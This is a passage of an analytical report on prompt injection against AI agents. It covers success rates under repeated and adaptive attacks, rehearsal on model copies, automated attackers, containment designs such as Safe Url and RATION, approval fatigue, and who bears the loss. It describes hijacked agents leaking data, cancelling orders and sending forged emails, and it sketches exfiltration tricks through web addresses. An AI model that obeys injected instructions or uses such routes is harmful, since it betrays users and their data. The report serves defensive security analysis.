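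For a given average success rate, variation between scenarios always lowers the chance that repeated attempts at one randomly chosen scenario will succeed. The formula therefore gives an upper limit for an attacker whose attempts don't improve. A buyer who knows only the single-attempt rate can use the formula as a pessimistic estimate, but it isn't reliable for an attacker who learns.

### Patient attackers and safeguards

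Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was vulnerable to hijacking when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and eight out of 14, the number of scenarios in Anthropic's later computer-use tests. If this test also used 14, attackers failed in three scenarios without safeguards, and the safeguards protected three more. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

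Some safeguards slow attackers down without stopping those who keep trying. In Anthropic's computer-use test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%. But after 200 attempts, attackers had broken 92.9% of the scenarios with safeguards and 85.7% without them, a difference of one scenario that could easily be chance. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the safeguards raised the average from about seven attempts to about 11. That increase matters a lot when an attacker gets only one attempt, but very little when they get 200.

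A safeguard against a patient attacker has to block every attack in a scenario or limit the number of attempts. Anthropic's safeguards may have blocked every attack on Opus 5 in the browser, where The Decoder reported no successes in 129 scenarios, though the attackers had only ten attempts at each. Many services limit password attempts by locking an account after a few wrong guesses, and a vendor could similarly block a website or sender after detecting its first injections. But that works only if the vendor can see the attacker's failed attempts.

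Most vendors don't publish enough for a buyer to judge how well their agents would withstand repeated attacks. In VentureBeat's comparison of four developers, only Anthropic disclosed how the attack success rate changed with the number of attempts.

### Attackers who learn from failure

The formula keeps *p* fixed, but an adaptive attacker tries to raise it. When CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with known attacks, the model seemed much more resistant than its predecessor, and the strongest attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then had red-teamers write new attacks for this model. The red-teamers developed the attacks on some of the tasks in a simulated office and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

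These attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments they weren't designed for, so attackers may not need to know much about a victim's set-up. The model is now several generations old, so the 81% describes how much a tailored attack could gain in early 2025, not how current agents would perform.

A more recent experiment suggests that good training can greatly reduce the gain. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an automated attacker to find injections that worked on four open-weight models, then retrained the models to resist them. They tested the retrained agents on a different benchmark, AgentDojo, starting with five off-the-shelf attacks. The attacks' average success rate was under 0.5% for three of the models and 2.24% for the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B.

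They then attacked three of the retrained agents with two search programs. In these programs, one language model rewrites the injection after each failure, and another scores how close the agent came to obeying it. Each program had about 250 tries at each of 40 tasks.

| Model | Weaker search, before retraining | Weaker search, after | Stronger search, before retraining | Stronger search, after |
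|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% | 0% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0% | 2.5% | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.0% | 5.0% | 92.5% | 10.0% |

The 0.5% and 10% hijacking rates come from different sets of tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of persistence. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose the 40 tasks in the persistence test because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected model. The 10% is therefore the share of known weak spots, four of 40, that a persistent attacker could still break. It is also the highest figure, and it belongs to GPT-OSS-20B, which had already done worst against the off-the-shelf attacks.

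But a stronger attacker might do better. The model that rewrote the injections had only four billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model, and He, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a larger budget might raise the success rate. The test also had only 40 tasks, so Llama's true rate could be about 7% even though its measured rate was 0%.

### Rehearsing on a copy

Attackers can test injections privately on their own subscriptions, so the average success rate of a set of attacks is a poor guide to what a victim will face.

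Suppose one of 100 candidate texts hijacks 90% of the copies of an agent that read it, and each of the other 99 hijacks 0.1%. The average success rate is (90% + 99 × 0.1%) ÷ 100, or almost exactly 1%. An attacker who picks a text at random for each of 1,000 users would hijack about ten of their agents. An attacker who has tested the texts beforehand would send all 1,000 users the most effective one and hijack about 900.

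The rehearsal is short. An attacker who tries each text once on a copy has a 90% chance of finding the good one, and trying each twice raises the chance to 99%. Repeating any success to make sure that it wasn't luck takes only a few more attempts.

If each of the 100 texts had succeeded 1% of the time, the average would have been the same and rehearsal would not have helped the attacker. A buyer who sees only the average can't tell these cases apart. Vendors could help by also publishing the success rate of the best single attack, measured over many runs and different users' tasks.

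The 90% in the example is invented, but some real attacks have had similar success rates. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a class of attacks that could succeed 95% of the time or more against GPT-5.1, an older model. These were direct injections, in which the attacker addresses the model without hiding the text in a document or web page, so they may not have worked as well through an email. The "compliance validation" email that OpenAI described in March 2026, which the agent found in the user's inbox, worked half the time.

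Criminals can also test phishing emails and keep the best. At the medical centre, an attacker who learned that the vacation-policy email worked best would have raised the click rate from the 12.7% average to 30.8%, a factor of 2.4. In the example with 100 texts, testing multiplies the success rate by 90. Testing probably helps more against agents because copies of the same agent share a model and standing instructions, so a trial on one copy reveals a lot about the others. Whether one employee clicks on an email is much weaker evidence about the next employee.

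Copies of a model do not behave identically, though, because they get different requests from users, read different pages, and produce output that varies by chance even when nothing else changes. An attack that worked in testing may therefore fail against the real target.

OpenAI gave its automated attacker a description of an AI agent, built by the start-up Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The attacker practised on a simulated version of the agent and could see which actions each attempt triggered. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. This was a single case, and the simulation closely resembled the real system.

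### Automating the search

Rehearsal would be slow for a criminal who had to write and test every candidate attack by hand. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that automated methods had struggled with indirect injection because attackers' goals vary so much that no single automatic grader could judge whether an injection had worked.

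A year later, OpenAI described an attacker model that it had trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from its successes and failures. Before using an injection, the attacker tests it in a simulator that shows how the target agent would reason and act. The attacker then revises the text and tests it again, several times if necessary. OpenAI reports that the attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports.

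OpenAI's attacker had an advantage over criminals because it could read the target's private reasoning, which the company doesn't show to users. OpenAI hopes this access will let it find attacks before anyone else does. Lacking it may slow criminals' efforts to automate their own search more than it prevents them from succeeding.

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a stronger attacker that it trained against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid hijacking, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new approaches.

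To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI does not say how many attempts or how much time each side had, so the gap may partly reflect greater effort by GPT-Red. GPT-Red had also trained against other models, some presumably closely related to GPT-5.1. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that only skilled people can find good injections.

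Ordinary criminals are unlikely to have access to GPT-Red or the resources to build an equivalent, because OpenAI keeps it internal and training it took about as much computing power as some of the company's largest training runs of this type. But the search programs in the *PIPETTE* experiment ran on models small enough for a good home computer, and the stronger one broke GPT-OSS-20B on 92.5% of the selected tasks before retraining. Such programs therefore seem to be enough against a poorly defended agent, while a well-defended one may require resources that few attackers have.

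### One weakness, thousands of agents

The competition that supplied those scenarios also showed that models from different companies share weaknesses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once, but some much more often than others.

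After the competition, the researchers tried the successful attacks on other models and in other scenarios. Some families of "universal" attacks often worked across both models and scenarios, possibly because the models follow instructions in similar ways. Attacks that had broken the more resistant models were especially likely to work on the less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true. A company that uses agents from two vendors therefore can't assume that an attack that works on one will fail on the other, particularly if one is much weaker.

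Shared weaknesses make the worst outcome larger even when the average stays the same. If 1,000 agents each had an independent 1% chance of being hijacked, an attack on all of them would hijack about ten, and the chance of hijacking more than 20 would be well under 1%. If instead an attacker who has not rehearsed chose one of the 100 texts from the earlier example at random and sent it to all 1,000 agents, it would hijack about one agent in 99 cases out of 100 and about 900 in the remaining case.

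The average is about ten in both versions. A single user has the same 1% chance either way, so the difference hardly matters to them, but it does matter to a company that runs the 1,000 agents or a bank whose customers use them. Staff who can deal with ten bad payments may not be able to deal with 900.

Human failures are not independent either, since everyone in a phishing campaign may receive the same email and some emails are much more effective than others. But the most effective email at the medical centre worked on 31% of its recipients, and the 54% in the small spear-phishing experiment came from emails that an attacker had to personalise. No email in the workforce studies worked on nine employees out of ten, while a single injection might well succeed in nine out of ten attempts against a weak agent.

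### The employee who always clicks

The argument about scale applies to people as well as agents. Criminals have sent phishing messages in bulk for decades, and AI can now personalise each one for a few cents. An attacker who needs only one victim gets many attempts at a large workforce.

The formula also applies when *n* is the number of people. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, people gave up credentials in response to 2.99% of the emails. At that rate, an email to 100 employees has a 95% chance of getting credentials from at least one of them. Even the least effective email at the medical centre, with a click rate of 1.82%, would have a 97% chance of getting a click from at least one of 200 people.

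Differences in gullibility slightly help an attacker who emails a whole department, because only the most gullible member has to fall for it. The true chance of at least one victim is therefore a little higher than the formula gives, as long as nobody warns their colleagues and the security team doesn't remove the email in time. Someone who keeps attacking one agent on one task lacks this advantage, because that target may never give in.

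An attacker who tries often enough will get into any organisation with a few hundred employees, and most organisations of that size tolerate the risk. This weakens the common argument against agents that a persistent attacker will always find a way in. If the attacker needs only one stolen password, replacing 200 people with 200 agents could reduce the risk, provided that the agents are hijacked much less often than people are phished and don't all share the same weaknesses. The comparison favours people more clearly when the attacker gains from every additional victim, as in payment fraud, because a good injection might hijack nearly all the agents that read it.

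Attackers also can't retry as freely against people. An employee who received two hundred phishing emails would probably become suspicious, and in the large studies employees reported roughly 6% to 17% of simulated emails. An agent usually starts each task with no memory of earlier attacks, unless its vendor gives it a memory or keeps a central record.

### Updating every agent at once

The similarity between copies of an agent lets one injection hijack many of them. The vendors' best reply is that they can keep a central record of attacks on all their users and then protect every copy by correcting the model or its safeguards, whereas an employer can't change every employee's habits overnight. OpenAI says it looks for attacks across the whole user base of Atlas, reproduces the attackers' techniques with its own tools and uses the results to improve its defences.

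Retraining a model can bring far larger gains than the 1.7 percentage points that phishing training achieved at the medical centre. OpenAI reports that the class of direct injections that succeeded at least 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On the newer model, 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections work. OpenAI also reports that the training did not make the model less capable or more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

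How much this helps victims depends on how fast the vendor acts. Suppose 1,000 agents a day read a web page with an injection that hijacks 90% of them. The attacker hijacks about 38 agents if the vendor takes an hour to notice and block the injection, and 6,300 if it takes a week. OpenAI calls its process rapid but doesn't say how long it takes to get a fix to every user after first seeing an attack.

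The vendor also has to notice the attack. A forged resignation letter would be discovered quickly, but if an agent quietly forwards a document, its user may have no reason to complain. Rehearsal makes detection harder because the attacker doesn't need to fail repeatedly against real victims. But rehearsing on the vendor's own service leaves traces, and a vendor that monitors for strings of failed injections could catch the attacker before the attack begins. The vendor can't do this if the attacker practises on their own copy of an open-weight model and the injection also works on the vendor's agent.

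Retraining may also fix less than it seems to, since GPT-5.6 Sol hardly improved on Gray Swan's benchmark. The *PIPETTE* experiment suggests one reason. He, Wang and colleagues compared two existing automated attackers on a small model, Qwen3-4B. One hijacked the model on 68.75% of the practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while the other hijacked it on 33.39% and collected 4,282. Yet the most effective of three new attacks succeeded on 47.5% of tasks against the model retrained on the larger collection, compared with 27.5% against the model retrained on the smaller one.

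The researchers think that the automated attackers kept finding the same few tricks in different words. Both attackers had rules to encourage variety, but the rules measured differences in wording, which don't require a new idea. When the researchers rewarded their own attacker for new techniques instead, the same kind of retraining brought the worst rate down to 20.0%. With 40 tasks, these differences are only a few hijackings, and the larger collection gave better protection in one of the four comparisons. Still, a vendor's claim to have trained its agent on thousands of successful attacks means little without the number of distinct techniques among them. Help Net Security recommends that buyers ask for this number, the share of ordinary work that the agent still completes, and results against an attacker who has hundreds of attempts.

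A central update can also make every user's agent more vulnerable at once, as GPT-5.5's lower score against known connector attacks suggests. Attackers can test their attacks on each new version as soon as it comes out. A company that runs an open-weight model itself has no vendor to update it.

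## What limits the damage when a person or an agent is fooled

A persistent attacker will eventually fool somebody in most large organisations, so the damage depends heavily on what happens next. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, most clicks did not lead to anyone giving up credentials. A criminal with a working password still has to turn it into money or useful data, and employers make this harder. Security engineers use the term "containment" for such limits on a fooled person or agent.

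Suppose an accounts clerk believes a fake invoice. The clerk may lack access to the system that holds suppliers' bank details, and the bank may refuse payments above a set amount. A manager may have to approve any new supplier. A colleague who received the same invoice may already have reported it. If the payment goes through, the bank may be able to recall it or may have to refund it. All these protections have some equivalent for agents.

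| Protection behind an employee | Equivalent for an agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Read-only access, browsing while logged out | Many useful tasks need the user's accounts |
| Payment limits | Limits enforced by software outside the model | A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total |
| Second approval | Confirmation by the user, or an automated check | Users may approve by habit |
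| Colleagues' reports | Monitoring by the vendor | A hijacked agent may raise no alarm |
| Reversal or refund | The bank's usual procedures | The law on liability is unsettled |

Payment limits carry over best from people to AI agents, because a bank can enforce them without knowing which of the two requested the payment. But they need adjusting for scale. If a refund agent can give each customer up to $50 and the same injection works every time, a criminal with 1,000 customer accounts could collect $50,000. A limit of $2,000 a day on all refunds combined would cap the daily loss at that amount.

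### The customer-service model

OpenAI's March 2026 post on designing agents explains containment with the example of a customer-service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. The worker acts for an employer but deals with outsiders, some of whom make threats or lie, for instance by claiming that a refund never arrived. The employer gives the worker rules about who deserves a refund, but expects that some customers will get around them. It therefore uses software to flag likely phishing emails and to limit how much any customer can receive, even if the worker believes a false story.

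The same limits work when an AI agent replaces the worker. They are deterministic, so the same request always gets the same result. A model trained to refuse large refunds might approve one on the 200th attempt, but a payment system with a $50 limit will reject a $5,000 refund every time. An attacker can still request $50 refunds repeatedly.

Such rules could have limited the damage when OpenAI's automated attacker hijacked the vending-machine agent, which sold an expensive item for 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order. Payment software that enforced a minimum price would have blocked the sale, and a check on who had placed the order would probably have blocked the cancellation.

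The model works best when software can limit the size of the possible harm. A company can decide it would survive losing $2,000 in mistaken refunds, but a single leak of a confidential document can cause all the damage at once.

### Sources, sinks and Safe Url

To protect information, OpenAI also uses source-sink analysis, an older method from security engineering. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email or web page that the agent reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending a message or following a link. An attack needs both. In OpenAI's example of the forged resignation, the source was the attacker's email and the sink was the agent's ability to write to the chief executive. An email assistant has to read email, so its designers can't remove the source and must guard the sink instead.

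Most attacks that OpenAI sees against ChatGPT are attempts to get secret information out of a conversation and send it to an outsider. OpenAI says the model refuses in most of the cases the company knows of. For the rest, OpenAI built Safe Url, which checks web addresses the agent is about to open.

A web address can carry data to the site it points to. An attacker might inject an instruction to load an image from the attacker's site, using an address that ends with the title of the user's confidential document. The attacker then reads the title in the site's log. The user may see nothing, because the agent can load the image in the background.

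OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why letting an agent visit only well-known sites is not enough to protect a user's data. Many reputable sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, so an attacker can route the data through one of them. A strict list of allowed sites would also produce frequent false alarms, which teach people to click through warnings without thinking.

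Safe Url instead compares the exact address with an index of public web pages, which a crawler builds without access to anyone's conversations. If the address is in the index, it existed independently of the user's conversation and is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, so the agent may open it. If it isn't, ChatGPT either tells the agent to find another way to do the task or shows the user a warning and asks whether to go ahead. OpenAI applies the same check to pages the agent opens in Atlas and to searches in its deep research tool.

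This approach doesn't depend on anyone recognising the injection, because even a perfectly convincing lie produces an address that is missing from the index. But OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself, and warns that a page may still contain misleading or harmful instructions. Safe Url would not have stopped the resignation letter, because the agent sent it by email.

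A patient attacker might also find a way around the index. They could publish 26 harmless pages, one for each letter of the alphabet, and wait for the crawler to record them. An injection could then tell the agent to open the pages in an order that spells out a password. The order would leak the password even though every address was already public. This would be slow and conspicuous, and OpenAI says it monitors for evasion attempts. Neither post reports how many leaks Safe Url stops.

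### What a person in the same job would have

OpenAI advises developers to give an AI agent the controls a human agent should have in a similar situation. This is good advice for refunds and payments, because employers have long dealt with people who lie to their staff for money.

The advice is less helpful for the agent that sent the resignation letter. An executive may let a human assistant send emails without approval, trusting the assistant to find it odd if a request for an out-of-office reply contained a resignation. The assistant also knows that a serious mistake could get them fired. A developer who copied this arrangement would give an agent the same freedom without the judgement and accountability that justified it. Controls on people are often lightest in the jobs that depend most on judgement, and an agent in such a job may need much stricter ones.

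In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Perplexity, make a similar point about computer access in general. They argue that organisations can give staff broad access because most people act in good faith, audits and real-world consequences deter the rest, and people can do only so much in an hour. Consequences do not deter an agent, and it can take many actions in the time a person needs for one.

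An agent's speed removes the delay between the mistake and the harm. An employee who types a password into a fake page may realise it a minute later and change the password before the criminal uses it. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an agent reads a customer's email, looks up other customers' records and sends them to the attacker, all within a single turn.

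A hijacked browser agent also has more authority than a criminal with a stolen password. The criminal usually has to log in from an unfamiliar device, and the bank may ask for a second proof of identity. The agent in Atlas clicks and types in the user's browser, "just as you would", in OpenAI's words. If the user is already logged in to the bank, the agent doesn't have to pass the login checks.

Atlas has a logged-out mode that withholds this authority. Willison, who is sceptical of browser agents, calls it "very smart". The mode works for holiday research but not for answering email. For work that requires an account, OpenAI's security chief recommended well-defined tasks, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart, on highly trusted sites.

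The user also can't count on the agent to report what happened. Employees sometimes realise their mistake and report it, but an agent that has mistaken the attacker's instruction for a legitimate one has no reason to raise an alarm. A vendor can keep a complete log of the agent's actions, which is more than most employers have for their staff, but a person or a program has to read it in time to limit the damage.

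Developers can limit an agent's access more strictly than employers can limit a person's. They can give an agent access to a single folder for ten minutes, but few employees could work under such conditions. OpenAI's question about human controls is therefore a good way to find the minimum controls that an agent needs.

### Confirmations and approval by habit

When an agent asks for permission, the user is supposed to act as a check, like a manager who approves a new supplier. But the manager reviews a few unusual payments, while the user may have to approve dozens of routine actions a day.

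The best evidence on how people handle such requests comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

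A 97% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more suggestive of carelessness because it means the same people do object when the question seems worth considering.

Anthropic also measured attention directly in an experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

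Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, whose classifier blocked 937 of them (89.0%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so having both review every command would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

These results need some caution, partly because Anthropic published them to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a bad command could not destroy anything they cared about. Real users might be more careful with their own files, and might look harder at a request to pay £5,000 than at a line of code. Still, the real effect would have to be far smaller than the measured one before confirmations could serve as a main line of defence.

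Automated review also misses some attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples designed to get past it. Even after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of them. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode. This is weak evidence for auto mode, because only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The effect was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where automatic review cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

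A sensible design would let software handle routine decisions and save the user's attention for the few that matter. Claude Code does part of this by returning to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A company can go further and require a second employee, who was not involved in the task, to approve large payments. That would be closer to the protection behind the accounts clerk than asking the busy person who started the agent for approval.

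### Removing a capability

An agent can't misuse a capability it doesn't have. Van hamme and colleagues assess the effect of restricting the capabilities of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In their case study, a developer who runs a small online booking business uses it to answer customers' emails and manage the company's database. The agent can run commands, send messages and change any record.

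MATRA scores the likelihood and the impact of each possible harm as low, moderate or high, and combines them into a risk score from 1 to 9. An attack usually takes two steps, such as hijacking the agent and then getting the data out. Assessors rate the likelihood of each step by the easiest method available to the attacker, and the whole attack gets the rating of its less likely step. A control that makes either step unlikely therefore makes the whole attack unlikely.

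| Harm | Control added | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent corrupts booking records by mistake | Read-only access to the database | High (6) | Moderate (3) |
| Injection overloads the database | Limits on queries and connections | Very High (9) | Moderate (3) |
| Injection leaks customers' records | Sandbox without network access | Very High (9) | Very High (9) |
| Injection leaks customers' records | Sandbox, approved email recipients and filtered output | Very High (9) | Moderate (3) |

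The best-known result, the drop from High to Moderate with read-only access, concerns an accident. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, but the agent misses the word "unpaid" and cancels paid bookings too, so customers receive refunds they did not ask for. Read-only access prevents this because the agent can no longer change any record, but it also prevents the agent from cancelling the unpaid bookings. Van hamme and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead prepare the change and wait for a person to approve it, which again depends on that person paying attention.

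Read-only access would not prevent the leak, which requires only reading. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, didn't lower the risk either. It stopped the agent's commands from reaching the internet, but the email tool and the chat application the developer used to talk to the agent both ran outside it. The chat application loaded images automatically and could leak data through their addresses. The risk fell only when the assessors closed all these routes. They rated a successful injection as highly likely throughout, because the agent's job was to read customers' emails.

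The approved list of recipients may be less effective than its score suggests. The attacker in this scenario is a customer, and a support agent presumably must be able to write to customers. The list would stop the agent from sending the records to a stranger, but not from including them in its reply to the attacker, unless something also checked the content.

The scores come from expert judgement, and a fall from 6 to 3 does not mean the risk halved. A score of 3 is also the lowest possible in MATRA for a high-impact harm, however unlikely that harm becomes. The case study is more useful for showing which routes remain open after a control is in place. A buyer can do the same for their own agent by listing every way data or money could leave the system.

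### Limiting accumulated risk

Fixed permissions let an agent do either too much or too little. *RATION* tries to avoid this by giving each task a risk budget. Before the task begins, a language model extracts limits from the user's request, such as the only permitted recipient of an email or a maximum of $200 per transfer. The system also checks records of similar tasks to see which tools they needed, how many actions they took and how much text the model processed. It sets the normal limit for each quantity at the 95th percentile, which only one in 20 of the earlier tasks exceeded.

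During the task, ordinary software checks every action the agent proposes and blocks any that break the user's limits or use an unexpected tool. If the agent has only exceeded its activity limit, the software holds the action, prompts the agent to reconsider, and then raises that limit by half. In one example, a price quote contains an injected instruction to email an outside auditor. The user named a different recipient, so the software blocks the email.

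Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks. On DTap, the hardest, it reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%, and the agent completed slightly more of its tasks under attack (69.1%, up from 65.7%). On the other three, the attack success rate fell from around half to 1.4% or less. A simpler defence that removed tools reduced the attack success rate on DTap further, to 11.2%, but the agent then completed only 27.3% of its tasks.

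Most of the improvement came from the limits in the user's own request. In the telecommunications part of DTap, these alone cut the attack success rate from 42.3% to 14.7%. Adding the list of expected tools cut it to 6.4%. The limits on unusual activity had no further effect there, though they did help on another benchmark. This fits the evidence from dark patterns that precise instructions make agents safer. It also means that RATION can take fewer limits from a request like "pay the invoices in my inbox", because the account numbers come from emails that an attacker could have written.

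Attackers who know about the system succeed more often. Two automated attackers that optimised their injections against RATION succeeded 12.0% and 15.7% of the time in the telecommunications tasks, compared with 6.4% for fixed attacks. Most of these successes relied on altering the descriptions of the agent's tools. The researchers had assumed these descriptions were trustworthy. When they restored the original descriptions before each run, both rates fell to 1.2%.

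RATION measures "risk" mostly by counting actions, not by estimating the money or data at stake. A single transfer can therefore empty an account without exceeding any normal level of activity, unless the user has set a limit on transfers. Du and colleagues designed the system so that an organisation can add its own measures, such as the total value of payments.

### Who bears the loss

Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most consumers whom a fraudster deceives into making an authorised push payment (APP), which is a transfer that the customer tells the bank to make. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), the sending bank must normally refund up to £85,000 within five business days, and may deduct up to £100. The receiving bank pays half of the refund. The sending bank can refuse if the customer took part in the fraud or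 was grossly negligent, although the negligence exception doesn't apply to vulnerable customers. The requirement covers individuals, charities and very small businesses, and excludes international payments.

It isn't clear that a victim whose agent was hijacked would qualify. The rule applies when the consumer "has been deceived into granting that authorisation", but an injection deceives only the agent, and the consumer may not know about the payment. They could argue instead that they never authorised it, which would invoke different rules, but the bank might answer that they had authorised the agent. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, expects the outcome to depend on how the UK's rules on consent, the bank's terms and unauthorised payments fit together. In the worst case, neither set of rules would protect the customer.

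Freshfields (2026), another law firm, suggests that regulators might apply the reimbursement rule by analogy to fraud through agents, but notes that they have given no guidance. In July 2026 the UK government consulted on whether the rules on consent and liability need updating for payments by agents. In December, RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* still said that regulation had yet to catch up.

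American law protects deceived people less than British law does. Regulation E, the main federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits their losses from unauthorised transfers, but it generally does not help people whom a fraudster has tricked into sending the money themselves. The United States has no national equivalent of the British reimbursement rule.

Lawyers disagree about who is liable for an agent's payments. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, calls the question largely settled between customer and bank. In its view, a consumer who gives an agent their credentials is responsible for its payments, even if it exceeds their instructions, unless they have told the bank that the agent's permission has ended or the bank breached its own security procedures. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that agents could dramatically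 increase what banks owe under Regulation E. Digital Transactions (2026) finds no established framework for dividing the loss between the customer, the agent's provider and the bank when a hijacked agent makes a large transfer.

Goodwin's reading is persuasive when an agent misunderstands its user and buys the wrong flight, much as a friend might overspend on a borrowed card. But a hijacking also involves a criminal whom the customer never authorised, and a court might decide that the criminal made the payment.

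Banks may try to settle the matter in their contracts. The blog post *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens now hold customers liable for what agents do with their accounts. Even if this is right, such terms may not decide a hijacking case. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Consumer Compliance Outlook) explains that a bank can't use a contract to make consumers bear more of the loss from an unauthorised transfer than the regulation allows. The terms would therefore matter mainly if the payment counted as authorised, which is the point in dispute.

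Businesses have less protection than consumers. According to Mondaq, a business customer of an American bank is generally bound by a payment that nobody authorised if the two had agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. A hijacked agent that uses the company's real credentials could pass such a procedure. The British reimbursement rule excludes all but the smallest companies.

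Disputes will also be hard to resolve. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the user authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Visa now requires companies that offer payments by agents to verify the user's instructions and keep records of them. American Express launched purchase protection for agents in April 2026, which The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes as the first from a card network. But in September six large banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, still called the allocation of liability "unclear and inefficient", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

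Until courts or regulators decide who bears the loss when an agent is fooled, anyone who lets an agent make payments should assume that they may have to. The safest spending limit for the agent is an amount they could afford to lose.

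## Whether a single-digit success rate is tolerable

A spending limit caps the money lost in one hijacking. Anyone deciding whether an agent is good enough also needs to know how many hijackings to expect. A success rate of 1% or 5% covers only attacks that reach the agent, so the expected number also depends on how much the agent reads and how often that material contains an attack.

### From a success rate to a yearly loss

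The expected loss is a product of six factors:

expected yearly loss = users × items each agent reads in a year × exposure rate × attack success rate × chance that containment fails × loss per uncontained hijacking

An item can be a web page, an email or a document. The success rate has to be for a single exposure, not for a scenario with ten or 200 attempts. If the testers measured it with safeguards on, the containment factor should cover only the protections they left out, such as a cap on payments. Otherwise the calculation counts the same protection twice.

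Suppose a million people each use an agent that reads 20 web pages a day. Together the agents read 7.3 billion pages a year. If one page in a million carries a workable injection, the agents encounter 7,300 injections a year, and at a 1% success rate 73 of these lead to a hijacking. If one page in 10,000 does, there are 7,300 hijackings a year. The table adds two other success rates, and all its inputs are assumptions.

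| Pages with a workable injection | Hijackings a year at 0.2% | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 15 | 73 | 365 |
| One in 10,000 | 1,460 | 7,300 | 36,500 |

An agent with a 5% attack success rate on the safer web is hijacked a quarter as many times as an agent with a 0.2% rate on the more dangerous one. Someone who doesn't know which web their agent will read can learn little from comparing the two percentages.

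Suppose containment fails in one hijacking out of five, and each failure costs $1,000. The 73 hijackings would then cost $14,600 a year, or about 1.5 cents per user, and the 7,300 would cost $1.46 million, or $1.46 per user. A company could probably absorb either amount, but a victim who isn't reimbursed would lose the full $1,000.

Multiplying averages also assumes the factors are unrelated. Attackers will presumably put their best injections where agents have access to money and few limits on spending it, which would make the true loss higher than the product of the averages. A company whose customers differ a lot should do the calculation separately for each group.

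### Injections on the public web

The exposure rate is the least certain of the six factors. Two groups have looked for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web with monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes one search, in which staff looked for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI", had the company's Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and then checked the results by hand.

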